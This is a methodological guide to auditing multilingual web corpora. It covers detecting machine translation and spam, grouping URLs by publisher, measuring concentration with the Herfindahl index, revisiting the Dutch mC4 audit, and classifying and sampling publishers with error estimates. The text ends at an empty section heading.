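The largest measurement of machine translation on the web relies on counting how many languages a sentence appears in. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, started from pairs of sentences in Common Crawl that appear to be translations of each other. If an English sentence matched one in Spanish and another in Portuguese, they put all three into a group. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

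Of these sentences, 57.1% had versions in three or more languages. Sentences in the ten smallest languages had versions in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Translation quality, as scored by a program, fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most translations of sentences that appear in many languages, and that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in small languages.

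The first conclusion is well supported, although people also translate some texts into many languages. Religious sentences, for example, made up 5.4% of the largest groups, compared with 3.4% of sentences in only two languages. The second conclusion is less certain. The researchers could calculate the share of all sentences that had a translation for only the 54 largest languages, so the figure is missing for smaller languages, where it would matter most. Their method of finding pairs also favours machine translations over human ones. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, and the findings don't apply to languages that translation programs don't support.

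To find out where the text came from, Thompson and colleagues also searched the web for 100 English sentences from the largest groups, all on the topic of conversation and opinion. Most came from shallow articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They found no sign that these articles had been translated into English, so English was probably the original language. When such a page appears in a small language, its text originated with someone who produces low-quality English articles, probably to earn money from advertising.

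An auditor who wants a current figure needs a way to recognise machine translation, and the available methods are poor. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) gave three models from 2025 sentences translated by people and by software, and asked which were which. In Swahili and Afrikaans, the models recognised only 14% to 46% of the machine translations.

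Language models can also mistake human translations for machine translations. On one set of Swahili sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations and wrongly flagged 25% of the human ones. If an auditor used it on similar text, it would flag a smaller share of a corpus that contained more machine translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on a more conversational set, flagging 46% of the machine translations and 23% of the human ones, but on the first set its two rates were almost equal. An auditor can't correct for these errors without knowing the rates for the corpus being audited. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same test.

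Smaller classifiers trained to detect machine translation were accurate on legal text translated by programs whose output they had been trained on. Yemanberhan and colleagues found that the classifiers missed many more machine translations when the program or the subject was new. Giving them passages of up to 300 tokens instead of single sentences helped considerably, which suggests that an auditor should judge whole documents.

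Some corpora come with labels for machine translation. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the classifier that sorted HPLT 3.0 by kind of text. That version labelled 3.3% of the English documents in HPLT 2.0 as "machine translated". Its score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 77% in the languages of its training data and 66% in 11 others. These scores cover all the labels together, so its accuracy on machine translation could be much lower or higher.

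Human readers disagree too. Oepen and colleagues asked speakers to mark unnatural text, including very obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents and another marked 1%.

The web page itself may be a better guide to machine translation than the wording. Thompson and colleagues report a remark by ParaCrawl's makers that simple rules against common translation plug-ins remove most of the text they collect in small languages that translation programs support. An auditor of FineWeb-2 can look for these plug-ins on the archived pages. Web addresses can also help. In an extra run on the Slovak corpus, a stronger model labelled 903,273 documents (3.4%) on Slovak subdomains of foreign websites as machine-translated. Nobody has checked that finding by hand.

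### Spam in Chinese corpora

Reading samples is slow, and the vocabulary of spam keeps changing. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for spam in a corpus's most frequent phrases. They trained a byte-pair encoding tokenizer on a small sample of documents. This method starts with small units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so a frequent phrase becomes a single token. A language model then used web search results to sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous fragments.

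A sample of 0.25% of the documents was enough to estimate the shares of these categories with an error of about 4% relative to the full corpus. The results varied greatly.

| Chinese text in | Polluted tokens | Largest kind of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.4% | adult content, 76.1% |
| mC4 | 25.4% | gambling, 23.2% |
| HPLT | 5.0% | adult content, 2.0% |
| CulturaX | 3.4% | gambling, 2.5% |
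| WuDao (a Chinese-only corpus) | 0.5% | anomalous fragments, 0.3% |

Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these figures are not shares of documents or of all text. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters. Spam repeats long phrases and so supplies many of the longer tokens. Some of the "polluted" phrases are also harmless in themselves, such as the title of a popular video game or the words for "watch online". The figure for OSCAR therefore doesn't mean that five sixths of its Chinese text is spam.

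Comparing the corpora is more informative, because the method was the same for all of them. CulturaX combines mC4 with OSCAR releases, yet its share of spam is far lower than either's, so its builders' filters probably removed most of it. The type of spam also points to different suppliers. A publisher table for Chinese mC4 should list many gambling operators, and if it doesn't, the auditor may have miscategorized them.

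Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to one Common Crawl snapshot from each year. The polluted share of Chinese tokens was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. With only one snapshot per year, it's hard to tell a trend from a temporary surge in spam. Either way, the results of checking one crawl can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Whether better text makes better models

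These checks matter for training models only if text quality affects the models. Van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, in two stages. First, professional linguists rated 200 paragraphs per corpus in 11 European languages, on a scale from "wrong language or not language" to "publishable text". The corpora were mC4, OSCAR, CC100 and MaCoCu, which was built by crawling national web domains such as .al for Albania.

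In the seven languages that all four corpora cover, 84% of the paragraphs in MaCoCu and OSCAR were at least normal running text, compared with 79% in CC100 and 64% in mC4. Maltese was the worst case, with 164 of the 200 paragraphs from mC4 in the wrong language.

Van Noord and colleagues then took XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained it further (continued pretraining) on each corpus's text in Albanian, Croatian, Icelandic, Serbian and Slovenian. They tested the resulting models on part-of-speech labelling, name recognition and two reasoning tasks. The ratings did not predict the results. CC100 came first with an average rank of 1.25, while OSCAR, one of the two best-rated corpora, came last of the four at about 3. OSCAR was also the smallest, but CC100 still led when the researchers compared the models early in training, before the amount of text could have much effect.

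This comparison may be flawed because XLM-R's developers had already trained it on CC100. Van Noord and colleagues suspect that this helped CC100, although they could not explain how. The models also only label text, and the researchers note that quality may matter more for models that write it.

Other evidence suggests that quality does matter. Penedo and colleagues trained text-generating models on a corpus before and after filtering it for quality, and the average test score rose from 18.0 to 21.9 in French and from 22.1 to 24.2 in Arabic. Kreutzer and colleagues found that a translation model's performance across 21 languages had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of text they rated correct, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the two multiplied together. Quality and quantity both seem to matter, which could explain why a large corpus with some bad text can work better than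 a small clean one.

The experiment by van Noord and colleagues left out Maltese, the most severe case. In the five languages they used for training, at most 12% of the paragraphs from any corpus were in the wrong language. Their tests also didn't examine authorship. A model can learn to recognise names equally well from a newspaper and from a content farm, so similar scores on such a task don't show that the two sources would teach it the same facts or opinions.

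## Grouping web addresses by publisher and measuring concentration

After checking the text, an auditor can group the corpus's web addresses, which may number in the millions, into a table with one row per publisher. The auditor shortens each address to its registrable domain, splits domains that host many independent authors and merges domains that belong to one organisation. The auditor then adds up the text in each row and ranks the rows. A mistake in any of these steps can put the wrong publisher at the top of the table or hide a large one.

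### From web address to registrable domain

The host name is the part of an address before the first single slash, such as forums.bbc.co.uk. Its registrable domain is bbc.co.uk. A program that kept only the last two parts of every host name would return co.uk and group the BBC with thousands of unrelated British companies.

Each registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .uk, has its own rules about what people can register, so no formula can find the right place to cut a domain name. Auditors instead use the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain with submissions from registries. A public suffix is the part of a name that the individual registrant doesn't control, such as com or co.uk, and the registrable domain is the suffix plus the part before it. The list usually changes a few times a week, so an auditor should use one dated copy throughout and report the date.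 Auditors can check their results against the registrable domain column in Common Crawl's index of web addresses.

Grouping host names by registrable domain can shrink a table considerably. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a dataset whose 80,213 web addresses came from 10,295 host names but only 8,155 registrable domains. Grouping also combines versions of the same site. In its 2023 audit of C4, the *Washington Post* counted en.m.wikipedia.org, the mobile version of the English Wikipedia, under wikipedia.org, as its journalists explained in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*.

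### Splitting platforms that host many authors

Blogger gives each blog its own subdomain of blogspot.com. An auditor who groups these blogs by registrable domain will count them as one enormous publisher. Hugging Face says this is why blog hosts top its ranking of domains in Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl.

The Public Suffix List offers a partial solution. Besides official endings such as com, it has a PRIVATE section for domains whose owners give subdomains to customers, such as blogspot.com and github.io. With this section switched on, waiterrant.blogspot.com gets its own row. But *tldextract*, a Python tool for splitting web addresses, leaves the section off by default, which puts all blogspot.com blogs in a single row.

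The PRIVATE section is also incomplete, because a platform's owner has to ask for it to be added. The list covers only domain names, so it can't be used to distinguish authors on platforms that give each one a folder, as in example.com/anna. The auditor has to write a separate rule for each large platform of this kind.

On a document-sharing site, the address may not identify the author. These documents should still count toward the total, but in a row labelled "document host, author unknown" rather than with the site as their author.

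Splitting a platform by subdomain can also hide a large publisher. The content farm in Slovak FineWeb-2 stands out when grouped under its two hosting domains, with 5.3% of the corpus. It becomes 2,851 rows when split by subdomain, each averaging about 490 documents, or 0.002% of the corpus. An auditor should therefore record both the platform and the subdomain, and rank the table by each.

### Merging domains under one owner

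Many organisations publish on several domains. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, google.com ranks second with 5.8% of the examples, while routledge.com has 3.8% and taylorfrancis.com has 2.6%. Routledge is an imprint of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, so the two domains together have 6.4% and should rank above google.com. The Public Suffix List doesn't record who owns a domain, so an auditor has to find this in legal notices, company registers and publishers' own lists of their titles.

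Whether to group web addresses by newspaper or by owner depends on the question. If a media group owns twelve newspapers with separate editors, a study of who wrote the text needs to count each newspaper separately, but a study of who could change what all twelve print needs to count the group as one publisher. The simplest solution is to record both the newspaper and the group.

Some operators hide their connection to their sites. DoubleVerify, a company that investigates advertising fraud, found more than 200 websites that a single group had filled with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). A table of domains would list them as more than 200 small publishers. The operators had left their instructions to a language model in the sites' code, and an auditor would have to search the archived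 pages for similar instructions.

Repeated wording can also expose a network of sites. 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* describes a spam operation that put the same disclaimer and privacy policy on every site. Searching for a sentence from one of these pages turned up many more of the operation's sites.

### Hijacked subdomains and expired domains

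The sites in that spam operation were on subdomains of well-known organisations, including Nvidia, Stanford University and the American broadcaster NPR. One subdomain that Nvidia seemed to have abandoned held more than 62,000 machine-written articles. A subdomain of vaccines.gov, a US government portal, had articles on topics such as the planes in the film *Top Gun*. An audit that attributes everything under vaccines.gov to the government would count these articles as official text.

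Even a well-run portal can be too broad to treat as one publisher. If a national portal has separate subdomains for the health ministry, the police and the courts, a single row for the whole domain gives the right total for the government but doesn't show which part of it supplied the text. For any large domain, an auditor should list the subdomains and read a few documents from each.

A domain's owner can also change. Many of the sites that DoubleVerify found were on domains whose previous owners had published legitimate material and then let the registration lapse. Axios mentions one connected to a financial blogger who had died. Since FineWeb-2 uses crawls from 2013 to 2024, it could contain both the blogger's posts and the spam under the same domain. To catch such cases, an auditor can count each large domain's documents by year and read samples from before and after any sudden change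 in the count.

### Measuring concentration

Once the table is ready, the auditor can measure how much of the text comes from a few publishers. Let s₁ be the largest publisher's share, s₂ the next largest, and so on down to sₙ. The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ.

The top-k share, the percentage of text that comes from the k largest publishers, is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of k and ignores how the text is divided within the top k. For example, the top-3 share is 90% whether three publishers have 30% each or have 80%, 5% and 5%.

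The Herfindahl index uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If shares are measured in documents, H is the probability that two documents drawn at random (with replacement) come from the same publisher. The effective number of publishers, 1 / H, is the number of equally large publishers that would give the same H.

Suppose that three publishers have 40%, 20% and 10% of a corpus, and thirty small sites have 1% each. Then

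H = 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 30 × 0.01² = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.213,

and the effective number of publishers is 1 / 0.213, or about 4.7. The table lists 33 publishers, but the corpus is about as concentrated as one with five equal suppliers. The largest publisher alone accounts for three quarters of the index, so a mistake about that publisher matters far more than a mistake about one of the small sites.

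The result depends heavily on how the auditor grouped the addresses:

| Grouping | Top-3 share | Herfindahl index | Effective publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 0.213 | 4.7 |
| The 40% site is a blog host with 400 equally large blogs | 31% | 0.053 | 18.7 |
| One owner runs all thirty small sites | 90% | 0.300 | 3.3 |
| Both of these | 60% | 0.140 | 7.1 |

An auditor who can't identify the owners of the thirty small sites can still give a range for the effective number of publishers. It is 4.7 if the sites all have different owners, and 3.3 if they all belong to a single owner other than the three large publishers.

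Published studies also show that measured concentration depends on the unit used. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) analysed 131,514 citations of web pages in chatbots' answers. The top 3,863 registrable domains accounted for 80% of them, as did the top 4,906 host names. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues built a corpus from the websites of German universities and other academic institutions. The ten domains that supplied the most text from web pages had 36% of the tokens but only 5% of the documents.

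The effective number doesn't identify the publishers. In the invented corpus of a shop, a newspaper and a church, it is 2.1 by documents and 2.2 by words, even though the shop is the largest supplier by documents and the smallest by words. An auditor should therefore publish the ranking along with the effective number.

Concentration may also be lower in a corpus than on the web. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls, partly because its crawler is designed not to overload websites' servers.

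### The 2023 audit of Dutch mC4

In June 2023, the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* published a ranking of the websites in the Dutch part of mC4. Its authors were Eva Hofman, a journalist at the magazine, and Joris Veerbeek of the Data School at Utrecht University. Techzine's *ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy* reported these shares:

| Site | Rank | Share | What it carries |
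|---|---|---|---|
| Docplayer | 1 | 3.6% | documents collected from elsewhere |
| tripadvisor.nl | 2 or 3 | 1.9% | travel reviews |
| uitspraken.rechtspraak.nl | 2 or 3 | 1.2% | court rulings |
| ebay.nl | 11 | 0.3% | advertisements |
| marktplaats.nl | below 11 | 0.2% | advertisements |

Judging by their shares, tripadvisor.nl came second and the court site, uitspraken.rechtspraak.nl, third. Techzine doesn't say whether the percentages refer to documents or tokens, which could make a large difference for a site with long documents. The ranking also lists the court site by host name but tripadvisor.nl by registered domain. Grouping the court site under rechtspraak.nl would add any text from the judiciary's other subdomains.

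These few figures limit how concentrated the whole corpus can be. If ebay.nl was eleventh with 0.3%, the sites in places four to ten had between 0.3% and 1.2% each, and no site below ebay.nl had more than 0.3%. The Herfindahl index must then be between about 0.0019 and 0.0054, which is equivalent to roughly 190 to 530 effective publishers if each site is counted as a separate publisher. The corpus drew on 2.5 million Dutch and Belgian websites, according to Infracom's *Are the Sources That Train Chatbots Reliable?* (2023), a second-hand account on a company's news page.

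The 3.6% for Docplayer measures how much text the crawler found on that site, not who wrote it. Docplayer gathered files from around the internet, including CVs, tax returns and job evaluations, so thousands of people and organisations probably wrote them. Users also write most of Tripadvisor's reviews and Marktplaats's advertisements. On the court site, however, the judiciary both writes and publishes the rulings. To find out who wrote the Dutch text, an auditor would need this kind of information as well as a table of hosts.

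*De Groene Amsterdammer* also pointed out that Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, ranked one place below the news site RTL Nieuws, and concluded that AI learns roughly the same amount from both. The ranks suggest that the two sites supplied similar amounts of text, but a site's influence on a model could also depend on how often the developer repeated each document and what other sites wrote about the same subjects.

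The article also linked the ranking to ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Techzine, the magazine inferred that mC4 was very likely used to train OpenAI's model, and Techzine found this plausible because few multilingual datasets existed. But even if OpenAI started from the same Common Crawl pages, its own filters and sampling weights could have produced a very different mix. Techzine describes one such quality filter, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit.

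For the same reason, the ranking can't directly test OpenAI's filter. Google built mC4 with its own filters, so Docplayer's presence in it doesn't show that OpenAI's filter would have let it through. Utrecht University's *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT* nonetheless summarises the investigation as finding that OpenAI's filter works rather poorly for Dutch. The ranking is better evidence about mT5, which Google is known to have trained on mC4.

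One day after the article was published, Van Raan (2023), a member of parliament, raised the inference in written questions to the Dutch government, *Het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen*. Van Raan asked the government to confirm that ChatGPT had trained on millions of unlawfully obtained documents from Docplayer, and whether it had used 594,000 articles from the newspaper *NRC*. Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, replied in August that the government had no information about how ChatGPT processes data and could not verify the findings.

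### Assigning countries to web addresses

A web address may also contain clues to a country, and Al Ghussin and colleagues used them to build FineWeb-CLaR, which they released in September 2026. For a sample of Common Crawl pages, they first compared the country clues in each address with the language settings in the page's code and in the server's response. Each page counted as a weighted vote for a country. They compiled the votes into a lookup table of 1,335,000 domains, host names and site folders. An entry counted as high-confidence if it appeared in at least three crawls and if one country had at least 20 weighted votes and 90% of the total.

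A program then checked all 30.9 billion addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 against this table. When it found no match, it looked for other clues, such as "uk" at the start of the host name, and finally checked the domain ending. It ignored endings that sites around the world use, such as .tv, .io and .ai.

More than a third of the labels came from the domain ending alone. Only 25.6% of all documents received a label, mainly because about five sixths of them are in English, which often appears on .com addresses. When Al Ghussin and colleagues combined all of FineWeb-2 with a small sample of English, 57.2% of the documents received a label. An auditor of another language can therefore expect coverage above 25.6%, though it will vary by language.

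Coverage is not accuracy, however. The researchers compared samples of 1,000 addresses per confidence level with two other signals, wherever these were available.

| Confidence of the label | Matches the country the page declares | Matches the server's location |
|---|---|---|
| High | 41.4% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Low | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Fallback clues only | 17.1% | 37.8% |

The labels from fallback clues match the server's location most often, but they aren't necessarily the most accurate. Sites with a French domain ending, for example, may tend to use French servers. None of the three signals is reliable enough to check the others against, so the table doesn't give an error rate. Al Ghussin and colleagues call their labels "weak auditing metadata" and advise against using them to infer where an author lives.

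A domain's country ending is weak evidence of who wrote the text on the site. Tripadvisor.nl is for Dutch readers, as its ending suggests, but the company is American and the reviewers could live anywhere. An auditor can use the ending to find candidates for a list of Dutch publishers, then check who runs each large site.

Text labeled with one country can also come from very few publishers, so the label can be a poor guide to who wrote it. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt, using up to 10,000 addresses for each. The median pair had text from 116 domains, but in 34% of the pairs, a single domain supplied more than half of the documents. That domain adds more than 0.25 to the Herfindahl index, so each of these pairs has fewer than four effective publishers, even if it has hundreds of domains. In 83 pairs, every document came from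 one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

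## Sorting publishers into kinds of institution and estimating the error

Grouping text by publisher gives an auditor a ranked table of organisations. To find out how much of a language's text comes from churches or governments, the auditor also has to categorise each organisation and add up the text in each category. Nobody can read every site in a corpus drawn from millions, so most labels come from lists, samples or software. All of these contain mistakes, so the auditor needs to estimate how much the mistakes change the totals.

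### Categories and hard cases

Categories from other studies may be too broad for an audit of authorship. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, sorted the websites behind three English corpora by purpose. Among randomly chosen sites, 71.2% were "organisation or personal" websites, a group that puts a diocese together with a hobbyist. These eleven categories keep apart the institutions that an auditor is most likely to ask about:

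| Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Government | ministries, councils, courts, police |
| State-controlled media | news outlets whose editorial line a government controls |
| Independent public media | publicly funded outlets that are editorially independent |
| Private news | all other newspapers, broadcasters and news sites |
| Religious body | churches, mosques, missions, Bible societies |
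| Encyclopaedia | Wikipedia and other reference works |
| Education | schools, universities, research institutes |
| Commerce | shops and other companies |
| Individuals | personal blogs, and forums where users write most of the text |
| Spam | content farms, hijacked subdomains, keyword pages |
| Unknown | sites whose operator the auditor could not identify |

This list has no category for charities or political parties. If they supply much of a language's text, the auditor should add one, as *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) does. Otherwise coders will probably put them under "unknown", which will then mix known organisations with unidentified ones.

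The general rule is to label a site by who is responsible for it, not by its subject. In *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (2021), coders disagreed about whether a site selling face masks belonged under health or sales. Such a site would count as commerce in a scheme based on publishers, because a seller is responsible for it.

A newspaper that a church owns is harder. One workable rule is to read twenty of its articles. If most of them cover general news, the paper counts as private news with a religious owner. If most cover the church's own teaching and activities, it counts as a religious body. Other cases need similar rules:

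| Site | Category | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| State university | education | funder: government |
| Ticket shop of a state railway | commerce | owner: government |
| Newspaper with moderated reader comments | private news | – |
| Casino articles on a hijacked ministry subdomain | spam | domain owner: government |

The wording of a category can change its size considerably. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2025), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, checked 200 sites from an existing dataset of government websites. The dataset's compilers had defined these as sites on domains that a national government registers and uses, but only 138 of the 200 fitted that definition. The site of the Louisiana Egg Commission, which a state agriculture department runs, did not. Bozzolan and colleagues then widened the definition to include any site that serves citizens and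 belongs to a public body or an organisation that a government largely controls, and 183 of the sites fitted. An auditor of authorship can drop the condition about serving citizens, because a ministry is responsible for its text whether or not the site serves them.

### Recording ownership and control separately

"State-controlled media" combines two facts about an outlet, that it publishes news and that a government controls what it prints. An auditor should store these in separate columns, along with the owner, the main source of funding and the date of each judgement, and work out the category from them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses a simpler version, with one label for a site's content and another for its funding. Wikipedia, for example, is reference material with non-profit funding.

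Control of a publisher can change, so an auditor who wants to describe who controlled a text when it appeared needs the publisher's classification from that time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the State Media Monitor database, which grades outlets on seven levels of control. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The paper applied the 2025 grades to pages crawled since 2013, so a Voice of America article from 2015 counts as controlled. With these grades, 58.3% of the English pages from American state media are classed as controlled, whereas with the previous year's grades none would be.

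### Existing registers

The easiest way to label publishers is to match them against an existing list, such as a press register, a directory of parishes or State Media Monitor. The list may not include web addresses. Li and colleagues had a language model fill in the addresses of each outlet's newspapers and channels, then checked every one by hand. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 state media outlets. Their list has only current addresses, so it can miss pages that an outlet published before moving to another domain.

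Registers also leave many sites out. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) matched 10,952 domains against DMOZ, a discontinued directory in which volunteers sorted websites by subject, and found only 2,182 of them. A site's absence from a register is therefore weak evidence about what kind of site it is. An outlet missing from State Media Monitor could be private, or the compilers could have overlooked it.

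Some registers over-represent sites that are easy to find. Bozzolan and colleagues found that about 98% of the addresses in a second list of government websites had official endings such as .gov. Germany has no such ending, so a list like this would miss most German government sites.

Commercial services that categorise websites have broader coverage, but they can be expensive or slow. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, would charge over $5,000 to classify 5,767 domains. Cloudflare's free service allows 100 requests a month, so classifying 10,000 websites would take about eight years.

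### Manual coding by speakers

Coders who read the language can use evidence that registers and software may miss, such as a bishop's name in a legal notice or a newspaper's known ties to a party. They should see the site's self-description, its legal notice and a few of its documents from the corpus. The documents matter because the domain may have changed hands since the crawl.

Manual coding is affordable for a few thousand sites. Longpre and colleagues paid 14 workers a total of $6,972 for 14,228 rows of annotations, about 49 cents per row. They trained the workers, held daily check-ins and reviewed the results after every 100 to 200 annotations. Coders who speak a small language may be harder to find, and in a small community they may know the publishers personally.

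### Software that reads a site's description of itself

Many websites have a page that explains who runs them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used such pages to describe the creators of 10.3 million English-language websites. It searched Common Crawl for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and paired each result with another random page from the same site.

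Lucy and colleagues could often tell from a page's address whether an individual or an organisation had created the site. They assigned "about-me" and "bio" pages to individuals and "about-us" pages to organisations. For pages labelled only "about", they trained a classifier on features such as the proportion of pronouns ("I", "we", "she") and of people's names. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 89.2 out of 100. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations.

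The researchers also extracted at least one social role, such as "teacher" or "pastor", from 77.7% of the individuals' pages, and at least one country from the self-descriptions of 63.2% of all the sites. Domain endings would have given a country for only 10.4% of the sites. A mentioned country isn't always the creator's own, since a company may list the places it ships to. In a manual check of 200 pages, the country mentioned most often was the creator's own for about 79% of the sites with a country.

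Lucy and colleagues used these labels to measure how often quality filters remove pages from different kinds of sites. One widely used set of rules discarded 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of pages from sites about law.

An auditor could adapt the method to other languages by searching for local equivalents of "about us", such as "over-ons" in Dutch or "tentang-kami" in Indonesian. They would need to replace the pronoun features for languages that often omit pronouns. The method misses sites without an "about us" page, and a spam operator can write a false one.

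Later studies give a site's pages to a general-purpose language model instead of training a classifier. Kerche and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose a category from the first 3,000 characters of each site's landing page. Its choice matched Cloudflare's label for 89% of 250 domains. Cloudflare's labels contain errors too, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, as does Al Ghussin and colleagues' comparison of country labels.

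Bozzolan and colleagues tested five openly available language models against labels they had partly checked by hand. With access to the live sites, the models separated government websites from others with 95% to 97% accuracy, or 93% to 95% for sites whose addresses lacked an official ending. Sorting sites into 13 categories was much harder. The best model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, had an average F1 score of 0.68 with access to the sites and 0.55 from the address alone. The reference labels for this task were incomplete, which probably lowered the scores somewhat.

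Those 13 categories were subjects such as business and news, so the scores may not apply to sorting by kind of institution. An auditor should also give the model archived pages instead of the live site, because a domain that once hosted a parish newsletter may have expired and now host a casino.

Any such classifier needs a large enough test in the language and categories of the audit. *WildSEEK* (2026) used a language model to sort websites into ten types and checked 50 domains by hand, an average of five per type. Even if a classifier gets all five sites of one type right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that type runs from 57% to 100%.

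### Classification from the text itself

The wording of a text might identify its publisher when neither the address nor the site does. *The Indonesian Religiolect Corpus* (Sachs, 2026) tests whether a classifier can tell Muslim, Catholic and Protestant writing apart in Indonesian. A religiolect is a variety of a language that a religious community uses. In the corpus, a Muslim report on floods uses "khutbah" (Friday sermon) and the Arabic-derived "musibah" (calamity), while a Catholic one describes the "Gereja" (Church) opening a public kitchen.

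Sachs collected about 3 million sentences from roughly 27 Muslim, 30 Catholic and 44 Protestant institutional websites. He removed references to Bible and Quran verses so that the classifier would have to rely on other wording. He then trained IndoBERT, an Indonesian language model, on 1.8 million sentences with equal numbers from each group, and tested it on another 200,000. It was right 88.3% of the time overall:

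| Source of the sentence | Labelled Muslim | Labelled Catholic | Labelled Protestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | **91.7%** | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Catholic | 5.2% | **86.4%** | 8.4% |
| Protestant | 5.2% | 8.2% | **86.6%** |

Catholic and Protestant writers share words such as "Yesus" and "Gereja", which may explain why the classifier confused them most often.

These are high scores for single sentences, but they probably overstate how well the classifier would do on a web corpus. Sachs does not report keeping any websites out of the training data, so the model could have learned to recognise a site's house style instead of a community's language. All the sentences also come from formal, edited websites, and he expects lower accuracy on informal writing.

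A bigger obstacle for an auditor is that the classifier has no label for secular text, so it would label a sentence from a shop or a government ministry Muslim, Catholic or Protestant. An auditor would first have to separate religious from other text, or retrain the classifier with a fourth category. Even then, it would identify a style rather than a publisher, so it would label a newspaper Catholic for printing a bishop's letter in full. Sachs also warns that such classifiers could be misused for religious profiling, which is a good reason to apply them only to institutions.

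### Labelling the largest publishers and sampling the rest

A few publishers usually supply much of the text, so an auditor should label all of the large ones by hand. There are too many small publishers to label them all, but they differ from the large ones and need their own sample. Longpre and colleagues labelled the 2,000 largest domains in each of their three corpora and 2,000 random ones. News sites made up 50% of the largest domains but only 5.3% of the random ones.

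Their estimates of token shares were very uncertain. For C4, the 95% interval for online shops ran from about 2% to 38% of all tokens. One probable reason is that they sampled sites with equal probability even though the sites varied greatly in size, so a few large ones could dominate the result.

An auditor can reduce this problem by dividing the tail into strata, or layers, by size and sampling each one separately. Within a stratum, the auditor picks random word positions and labels the publisher of the document at each position. A publisher with twice as much text is then twice as likely to come up, and the share of draws that land on religious publishers directly estimates their share of the words. Here is an invented example:

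| Stratum | Share of all words | Draws | Religious | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 largest publishers | 60% | all labelled | 10% of words | none |
| Medium publishers | 25% | 200 | 30 (15%) | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Small publishers | 15% | 200 | 12 (6%) | 3.5% to 10.2% |

The religious share of the whole corpus is the average of the three shares, weighted by size:

0.60 × 10% + 0.25 × 15% + 0.15 × 6% = 10.7%.

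The sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. It would be about 3 points with 400 draws from the whole corpus and no separate labelling of the largest publishers.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. If a share p of n draws is religious, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare categories. If none of 200 draws is religious, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that there were no religious publishers. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

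### Checking whether coders agree

Sampling intervals assume that the labels are right. To test this, two coders should label perhaps 200 of the publishers without seeing each other's answers. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), one coder wrote the category rules while going through the websites, a second coder then labelled the same sites, and the two resolved conflicts by changing a label or a rule. An auditor who uses this procedure should calculate agreement before resolving the conflicts, because afterwards it will be close to 100%.

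The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If two coders each call a random 2% of sites religious without looking at them, they will agree on about 96% of the sites. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In the COVID-19 study, three people sorted 1,000 websites. All three agreed on 477 of them, two agreed on 423, and all three disagreed on 100. Fleiss' kappa, a version for several coders, was only 0.50. The coders handled doubtful sites differently, and one of them put every such site into the same category. An "unknown" label and written rules for hard cases might have prevented much of this disagreement. Lucy and colleagues, who used detailed criteria for the narrower task of marking the words people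 use to describe their own roles, reached a kappa of 0.84.

### Correcting for classifier error

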